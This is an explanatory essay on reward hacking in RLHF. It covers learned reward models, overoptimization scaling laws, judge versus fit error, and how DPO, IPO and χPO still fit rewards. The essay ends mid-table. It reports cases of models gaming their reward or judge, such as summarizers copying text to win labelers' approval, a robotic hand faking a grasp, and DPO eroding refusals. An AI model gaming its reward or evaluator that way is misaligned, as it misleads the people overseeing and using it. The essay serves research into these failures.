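# Can optimizing directly on pairwise judgments avoid the reward hacking of learned reward models?

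## Learned reward models, their exploitation, and the case for doing without them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. These are usually pairwise judgments, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training involves far more answers than people could read, so developers normally train a second network, the reward model, on past judgments and use its scores in place of new human judgments. With enough training, the language model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured objective without improving, or while worsening, what its designers wanted it to measure.

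Several newer methods train the language model directly on pairwise judgments, without a separate reward model. Part of their appeal is the idea that removing the reward model should leave the language model with no mistakes to exploit. Whether this is true depends on whether those mistakes were the reward model's own or came from the people (or machines) whose judgments it imitates.

### From judgments to a trained policy

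A language model can be treated as a policy, a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Training shifts probability from some answers to others. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed an early version of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had labelers choose the best of four texts instead of scoring each one, because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons proved almost as useful in synthetic tests. They needed a reward model because a policy trained for 2 million episodes, while the summarization experiments had only about 60,000 human judgments.

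The version that became standard appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model of 6 billion parameters to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well on it. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the comparisons don't represent the preferences of a single judge.

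The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a single score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so engineers fix the zero point by convention. To fit the scores, they adjust the network until it minimizes the average, over all the judged pairs, of

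loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the network gave the actual winner a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave the winner only 27%, so confident mistakes add the most. But the loss is computed only on answers that labelers compared, so the score for an answer unlike any of them is an unchecked extrapolation.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to earn a high score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from, the reference policy π₀:

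R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

If the trained policy has become ten times as likely to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure, in nats, of how far training has moved a policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers near those the reward model was trained on.

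Many developers have since switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Reward models are still in use, at least for work that no program can check. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) uses one as the main reward for open-ended tasks.

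### Measuring overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained a range of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with a little optimization but got worse with more, falling well below the quality the reward model predicted. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This rise and fall of true quality under continued optimization is called overoptimization.

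Measuring overoptimization properly takes a great many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favor of the one with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized policies of 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in a few runs) against a proxy and recorded the gold scores of the policies' answers.

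They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself never changes: it writes n answers, and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence of this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 answers amounts to about 6 nats. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty at all. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

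- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the curves (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). Roughly, α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and bends down more gently. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

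Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula extrapolated to the new data. This is stronger evidence than a fit made after the fact, which is easy to get with two free coefficients.

Results on single questions are messier than these averages. One riddle in the experiment was what is full of holes but still holds water. Choosing from 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Choosing from 100, it picked a nonsensical answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. By 30,000 answers, its pick was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge, so some of the gold model's scores are odd too.

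β decreased smoothly as proxy size increased. Proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. The larger policy started out better and so gained less from optimization, but it overoptimized no more than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

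Quality falls, rather than just leveling off, when the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves. Random noise alone doesn't usually cause this. If the proxy score is the true value plus random noise, picking the highest score selects partly for luck, and if the noise varies as much as the true value does, only half of the apparent gain is real. But with well-behaved noise the true value still rises, only more slowly. Errors can grow if, for example, longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy then rewards length without limit, and optimization pushes the policy to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this second kind of error.

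A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to optimize against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that errors can be small on average over the data but large and positive in some region, and that optimization ends up in that region. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the problem to compressing truth, tone, safety and other qualities into a single number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

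Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain in reward depends on the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one, starting from a toy model in which the values of all possible answers follow a bell curve and someone compares M pairs chosen in advance. Those pairs include at most 2M answers, and the data provide no information about the rest. The most anyone can do is pick the best of the compared answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A KL divergence budget of K nats also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K), and letting K far exceed log M risks overoptimization.

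Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for M. Log M reached 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm for that proxy, though it fit the larger proxies better. The gain clearly grows slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. A limitation is that they selected and reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

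Other work has tried to reduce the error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models helps. Collecting new judgments and refitting the reward model also helps. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score, so each additional round would add less than the one before. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) roughly matched this prediction. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never vanished, and the improvement began to flatten after three rounds. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) forced the reward model to build its score from a few non-negative factors. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately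 longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.123 for their model, compared with 0.488 for a standard Bradley–Terry model.

### Fit error and judge error

The gold-model experiments all measure only fit error, which is the difference between the verdict a fitted model predicts and the verdict the judge would give. The judge can be a person, a crowd, a language model, a trained preference model or anything else that gives verdicts when asked. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the judge is right by definition. Real judges also introduce judge error, the difference between their verdicts and what people really want. Gao and colleagues call the absence of judge error the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

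An invented case keeps the two apart. Take a factual question with several possible answers:

- A is correct and short. Its true value is 1.
- B is correct but padded, and worth 0.8.
- C is wrong but persuasive, and worth 0.

The judge prefers C to A 60% of the time, C to B 70% of the time, and A to B 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0 for B, 0.41 for A and 0.81 for C reproduces both 60% figures and gives C a 69% chance of beating B, which is only one percentage point off. Despite this close fit, the policy that maximizes the modeled reward always gives answer C, which has a true value of zero.

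Suppose there is also an answer D, of a kind that no labeler has seen. The reward model has to extrapolate, and it overrates D, giving it a score of, say, 1.5. That score implies that D would beat C two times in three. In fact the judge, if asked, would rightly reject D 95% of the time. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score now gives D.

Asking the judge to compare D with A quickly exposes D, which would win a majority of five comparisons about one time in a thousand. With C, asking the same judge more times makes the wrong verdict more likely. C wins a single comparison with A 60% of the time, but it wins a majority of 101 comparisons about 98% of the time.

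In real data, fit error and judge error tend to occur together. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then looked at the edits that also shortened the summary. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The 14-point gap is fit error, a bias toward length that the labelers did not share. In the other 24% of cases, people preferred the longer original, which could reflect judge error, ordinary disagreement or edits that did not help.

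Ziegler and colleagues report a purer case of judge error. Their summarizing models became "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred the results even to human-written summaries. This may be because the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, or because some labelers checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. In either case, the reward model had learned the labelers' preferences correctly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it is dangerous to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since good ratings from them show that the model fits their judgments but not whether those judgments capture what matters.

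### The argument for going direct

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, set out the general case against fitting a reward model. The policy drifts away from the answers on which the reward model was accurate. The reward model overfits its limited data. The preference formula behind it may be wrong. And quite different reward functions can explain the same judgments, some of them much worse to train on than others. Applied to reward hacking, the case for direct methods comes down to four premises:

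1. The policy exploits the fitted model's errors about the judge.
2. A direct method has no fitted model.
3. Comparisons carry enough information to optimize on.
4. The judge stays right about the answers that optimization produces.

If all four premises are true, optimizing directly on the judgments leads to good answers without reward hacking. The first is well supported by the curves from Gao and colleagues and the human data from Stiennon and colleagues. But it is weaker than it may look, because a policy that exploits fit error may also exploit other things, and the argument needs premise 4 to cover those. Without premise 4, the other three rule out answer D but not answer C.

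Premise 2 is not true by definition, although many people once took it that way. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) recalls that researchers at first considered direct methods immune to reward hacking because training involved no new samples from the policy. The best-known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate network but keeps a reward inside its own formula. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that methods of this family can suffer reward hacking even when the policy is still close to where it started.

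On premise 3, a comparison yields one bit, which is little information for training billions of parameters. The upper bound from Aouad and colleagues holds for every policy that draws on M comparisons chosen in advance, regardless of how it fits a proxy, and even if it uses the raw comparisons without a reward model. Under their assumptions, dropping the reward model therefore cannot raise the √log M ceiling. At best, it can keep performance from falling below that ceiling. The theorem does not cover methods that pick new comparisons as they learn, which Aouad and colleagues leave for later work.

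C was constructed as a counterexample to premise 4, so it doesn't show how often real judges meet answers like C or whether optimization steers policies toward them. Discouragingly, in a preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained on a live AI judge's choices between two solutions hacked that judge faster than a policy trained on the judge's verdicts about single solutions.

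### Kinds of direct method

Methods called "direct" have little in common beyond the lack of a reward model. They differ in who or what judges the comparisons, whether the answers are sampled from the current policy or taken from a stored set, and whether the comparison is between two answers or two whole policies.

DPO in its original form trains on stored pairs of answers that people have already judged. The same loss also works on new pairs, and the experiments in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) include DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with a language model judging answers during training. Zhang and Ying instead make a copy of the policy with slightly altered parameters, have both versions produce answers, and ask human evaluators to compare them. If the copy's answers win more often, the policy's parameters move in the direction of the alteration. They contrast this with earlier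 work by Tang and colleagues, which assumes an oracle that ranks whole policies by their true value without error.

*ComPO* (2025) introduced an unusual way to compare policies without looking at their output, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) develops it. The "oracle" in these papers is a calculation on stored pairs of answers. A policy counts as better than a nearby one if it gives the preferred answer a higher likelihood and the rejected answer a lower one.

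| Method | Who answers | Answers | What the comparison is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original form | People, in advance | Stored | Two answers |
| Online DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Direct Advantage Regression* | A language model | Fresh | Two answers |
| Pairwise reward in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A language model | Fresh | Two answers |
| Zhang and Ying | People | Fresh | Answers from a policy and from its altered copy |
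| Tang and colleagues' ranking oracle | An oracle, by assumption free of error | None needed | Whole policies |
| *ComPO* and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* | A calculation on past labels | Stored | Whole policies |

A judge sees answer D only in the table rows with fresh answers. Methods that work from stored pairs never have it judged, whether or not they use a reward model. Whether answer C is rejected depends on the judge, and the only one in the table certain to reject it is the error-free oracle, which is hypothetical.

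## Direct preference optimization still fits a reward

According to premise 2, a direct method has no fitted model, so the policy has no model errors to exploit. DPO is the obvious method to test this on, since many later methods are variations on it. Standard RLHF assumes that a reward model trained on collected answers will also be accurate on the new answers that the policy produces. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues describe DPO as a way to bypass this assumption, because it learns a policy directly from the collected data. But the derivation of DPO shows that it still makes the assumption, about the policy itself instead of a separate reward model.

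### How the reward gets inside the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty of weight β. For any reward function, this problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so no other policy does better.

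Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels out of the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the remaining expression into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

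loss = −log σ(β log [π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π₀(loser)])

This is the loss that engineers use to fit a reward model, with β log(π/π₀) in place of r. That quantity, the implicit reward, is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. In "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express any reward function, up to a per-prompt constant that affects neither the predicted judgments nor the best policy.

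Each training pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the push is stronger when the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order. Training therefore still fits a reward to a fixed set of judgments, and the same calculation produces the policy that maximizes that reward.

The invented answers A, B and C from earlier illustrate the equivalence. Suppose the reference policy gives the short correct answer A 50% of the time, the padded answer B 40% and the persuasive wrong answer C 10%. The fitted scores were 0.41, 0 and 0.81. With β = 0.2, DPO produces a policy that gives A 39% of the time, B 4% and C 57%. Its implicit rewards are −0.05, −0.46 and 0.35, which have the same gaps as the scores. Fitting a separate reward model and then optimizing it perfectly with reinforcement learning would produce the same policy. Either way, the average true value of an answer drops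 from 0.82 to 0.42.

DPO performed well in its first tests. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred its output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on a learned reward. In a test on film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied both the judgments and the true reward. DPO earned more true reward than PPO at a given KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself. These results are evidence that DPO optimizes efficiently, but they don't show that the reward it fits is safe to optimize. In a dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and the paper leaves open whether this was reward overoptimization.

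### The same rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, followed up with the first systematic test. They compared DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues had proposed, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). *Generalized Preference Optimization* treats the three as members of one family. Each one takes the gap z between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, and applies a different loss to it:

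- DPO uses −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the gap grows.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero for any gap of 1 or more.
- IPO uses (z − 1)², which is zero at a gap of 1 and rises again beyond it.

The policies were open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They were trained on the Reddit summarization data with seven values of β for each method and size, for 63 combinations in all. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference, so β in effect sets a KL budget. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, at four checkpoints during training and at the end.

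For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, runs with loose KL budgets did best after about 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, with win rates in place of gold scores, fits these results with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fits about as well. The experiment therefore confirms the rise and fall but not the exact formula.

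The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest models overoptimized least. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies overoptimized no less than smaller ones, but that larger reward models were harder to exploit. In a direct method the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

IPO did better than the other two methods. It ended training at a lower KL divergence for the same β, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimization.

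Part of the decline involved answer length. Rafailov and colleagues used a linear regression to measure how much of the variation in implicit reward length could explain. Length explained more for small models and tight KL budgets, and they suggest that a model with little capacity to spare relies on the simplest pattern in the data. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the policies still overoptimized, possibly more than before.

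Developers would have had trouble spotting any of this from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting judgments had little or no relationship to the win rate. For IPO the relationship was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no more informative than the accuracy.

People judged the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results, so a falling win rate could partly reflect a difference in how they judge. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had compared GPT-4's judgments of these summaries with people's and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did, but that bias should raise the win rate of overlong summaries, so it can't easily explain the decline.

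### Probability on answers nobody judged

An example from the 2024 paper shows how a policy can fit its data perfectly and still go wrong. A prompt has three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Labelers compared y₁ with y₂ twice, preferring each once, and never judged y₃.

The DPO loss for these data depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂, and it is lowest when the gap is zero. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, a policy that produces each of them half the time reaches the minimum. But a policy that produces each of them one time in a million, and y₃ the rest of the time, has the same loss. The loss stays at its minimum even as the probability of y₃ approaches 1. Here y₃ corresponds to the earlier answer D.

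An ordinary reward model fitted to the same two judgments could also give y₃ any score. But in standard RLHF, the policy's own samples at least incur a KL penalty when they move toward y₃. DPO never samples from the policy, and it imposes the penalty only through the formula for the implicit reward. If the policy moves to y₃, the implicit reward of y₃ rises to whatever level makes the move optimal under the penalty.

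The example is artificial, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while putting probability on answers outside the data. Contradictory judgments, which are common in real datasets, help to meet those conditions. The number of possible answers also far exceeds the number of comparisons, so the policy can change in many ways without affecting the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated wherever the reference probability is small. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million gives it an implicit reward of 6.9β, the same as raising it from one in a thousand to certainty.

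Rafailov and colleagues also ran a small simulation to test whether training finds these bad solutions. They trained a recurrent network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single preference between two sequences of actions. The network first learned to imitate the preferred sequence. DPO, IPO and SLiC then all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the probability of the two judged sequences fell. The simulation had no judge error and involved no language model, so neither can explain the result.

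More data would help with unseen answers, but another kind of fit error would remain even with unlimited, consistent judgments. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can express every reward function only if the policy can express every probability distribution. A real network can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. DPO then fits the closest reward that the network can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

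Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable number θ. The answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so all three are equally likely at the start, when θ = 0. Almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first is better, so DPO increases θ to make it more likely, but this also makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely. With β = 1, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to about 9%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, even though every judgment came from the true reward. Maximizing the true reward under the usual KL penalty could not have lowered the average reward below its starting level.

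A model with one adjustable number is much simpler than a language model, but the example shows that having no separate reward model can be a disadvantage, because the same network must both represent the reward and be a good policy.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze DPO as a prediction problem in which the policy predicts the winner of each comparison. They trace its errors to preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, networks with too little capacity, and limited data, which are all forms of fit error. They also explain that a correct prediction means only that the policy has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one than it was under the reference, and both answers may have become less likely.

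Suppose the winner and the loser each start with a probability of 10%. After training, the winner is at 5% and the loser at 0.5%. The loss has gone down because the winner is now ten times as likely as the loser, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and study where the probability goes.

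They began with the simplest case they could find, training on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and various forms of "Yes" became more likely. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to answer "Maybe", "No" or "Never".

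The cause is how a language model represents words. It stores a vector for each word, and one step of DPO shifts the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Words whose vectors point in that direction gain the most probability. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common. If we picture "Never" as an emphatic "No", then moving from "Never" toward "No" is a move toward agreement, and "Yes" lies further in that direction.

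The same thing can happen with full answers. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that usually refused dangerous requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. An automatic judge preferred refusals to answers that complied, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. The judge's preference for refusals was correct, but comparing two refusals gave no information about harmful answers, which gained much of the probability.

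To predict which pairs cause displacement, they scored how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were. The score ranked groups of training pairs exactly by how much displacement they caused, while the number of text edits between the answers did not predict it. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a supervised term that trains the policy to keep good answers likely also prevented it, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

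Displacement is not always harmful, but the loss looks the same whether it is or not. The reference policy has usually been trained on the preferred answers already, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In the 2024 summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first while the preferred answers lost probability, and worsened only after those answers had lost more. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where the probability presumably goes to answers that are about as good.

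### Restraining the fit

IPO deals with a specific weakness of DPO. If one answer won every time it met another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, because the logistic function reaches 100% only at infinity. DPO then keeps pushing the loser's probability toward zero, whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty loses its force. Many pairs in real datasets have only one judgment, so every one of them looks like a certain win. IPO gives the gap a finite target instead. In the notation of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the loss is

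(log [π(winner)/π(loser)] − log [π₀(winner)/π₀(loser)] − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the strength of the regularization. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and training stops once the winner has become about 150 times as likely relative to the loser as it was before. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not, which fits the better control that IPO showed on Reddit summaries.

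Because IPO's target is finite, a policy can reach zero loss and still favor the loser if the reference policy favors the loser by a factor of more than 150. More importantly, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO limits the ratio between two judged answers, but not how far either one moves from the reference, so the probabilities of both can shrink together. IPO therefore has the same solution as DPO in the three-answer example, with all the probability on y₃. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

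Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, target poorly covered answers directly. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy where its fitted reward is reliable, and they add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), aims for a high value of

average reward − β · χ²(π, π₀) − β · KL(π, π₀)

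Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π₀, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm. For an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely, the ratio is 1,000 and the logarithm is 6.9. Repeating the DPO derivation with this objective gives the same loss, but with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) in place of log(π/π₀) and a cap on the gap. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty alone can raise an answer's probability by a factor of roughly e^(R/β), while χPO limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are about 22,000 and 11.

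The reason for choosing this divergence is statistical. A reward fitted to the reference policy's answers has some typical error ε on those answers. Huang and colleagues prove that on another policy's answers the average error is at most about ε · √(1 + χ²), so the penalty grows along with the possible damage. From this they derive a guarantee. With n comparisons, and a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of any chosen rival policy by at most an amount proportional to

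√(C · log N / n)

Here N is the number of candidate policies, and C measures how poorly the data cover the rival. C is the ratio of the rival's probability of giving an answer to the reference's, averaged over the rival's own answers. If the rival always gives the same answer and the reference gives it half the time, C = 2. If the reference gives it only 1% of the time, C = 100, and the same guarantee takes 50 times as many comparisons.

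χPO does not need data that cover every policy it might produce, which DPO does. The promise is correspondingly modest: the result will be nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well. The proof also assumes that judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared answers come from the reference policy, that the implicit rewards are bounded, and that the ideal policy is among the candidates. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If preferences can take any form, Huang and colleagues show, no method that learns from fixed data can give a guarantee of this kind.

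They illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers and 100 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/200. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The fourth answer is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess between them. If it guesses wrong and β = 0.1, DPO gives the worthless rare answer about 60% of the time, and the policy's average value falls to 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. χPO gives that answer about 3% of the time and reaches 0.47 by relying on the safe answer. Raising β would limit the damage from a wrong guess, but would also keep DPO from improving much on the reference. In a more elaborate version of the example, DPO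 fails at every value of β, and adding a supervised term doesn't fix it. A supervised term did help in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, so it can be useful in practice even though it doesn't protect DPO in general.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge of the results. Win rates were as follows:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
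|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods are practically tied. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, which is when overoptimization should be worst. It still lost 8.5 points between one pass and four at β = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence comes from one small model on one task.

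Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, addresses the mismatch between the reward and what the network can express by adding extra variables to the DPO loss. These let the fitted reward take values that the policy alone could not represent, and they can absorb the part of the judgments that would otherwise push the policy in a bad direction. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in language model tests. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes CPO, which has a setting γ that controls how strictly training enforces the recorded preferences. CPO is identical to DPO at γ = 0, and the paper recommends a lower γ when developers have less confidence in their data.

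### Why better fitting leaves judge error alone

These methods can make better use of the judgments or respond more cautiously to gaps in them, but all of them get their only information about quality from which answer the judge preferred. Filtering out similar pairs and expanding the set of possible rewards both reduce fit error, but neither detects when a judge has preferred the worse answer.

Answer C shows this for IPO. If the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time, DPO converges to a gap of 0.41 in favor of C. IPO, with its target of 1, converges to a gap of 0.2, so it still favors the wrong answer, but less strongly.

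χPO's guarantee does not help here either, because the "true reward" in the theorem is the reward that generates the judge's verdicts. By that standard C is the best of the three answers. The reference policy gives it 10% of the time, so its coverage coefficient is only 10. With enough comparisons, the theorem promises a policy that the judge rates nearly as highly as one that always answers C.

Stronger regularization limits the harm by keeping the policy close to where it started. In the earlier calculation, doubling β from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the share of C from 57% to 30%, which is still three times its share under the reference policy. The same setting would hold back a good answer just as much if the judge had been right.

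## What fresh judgments correct

DPO in its original form drops the separate reward model but keeps the stored judgments. Collecting on-policy judgments, by continuing to ask the judge about answers the current policy produces, is a separate change. People often conflate the two, but a developer can make either change without the other. A developer can also sample from the current policy during training without showing the samples to the judge.

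| Method | Separate reward model | Training samples the current policy | The judge sees the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | No | No | No |
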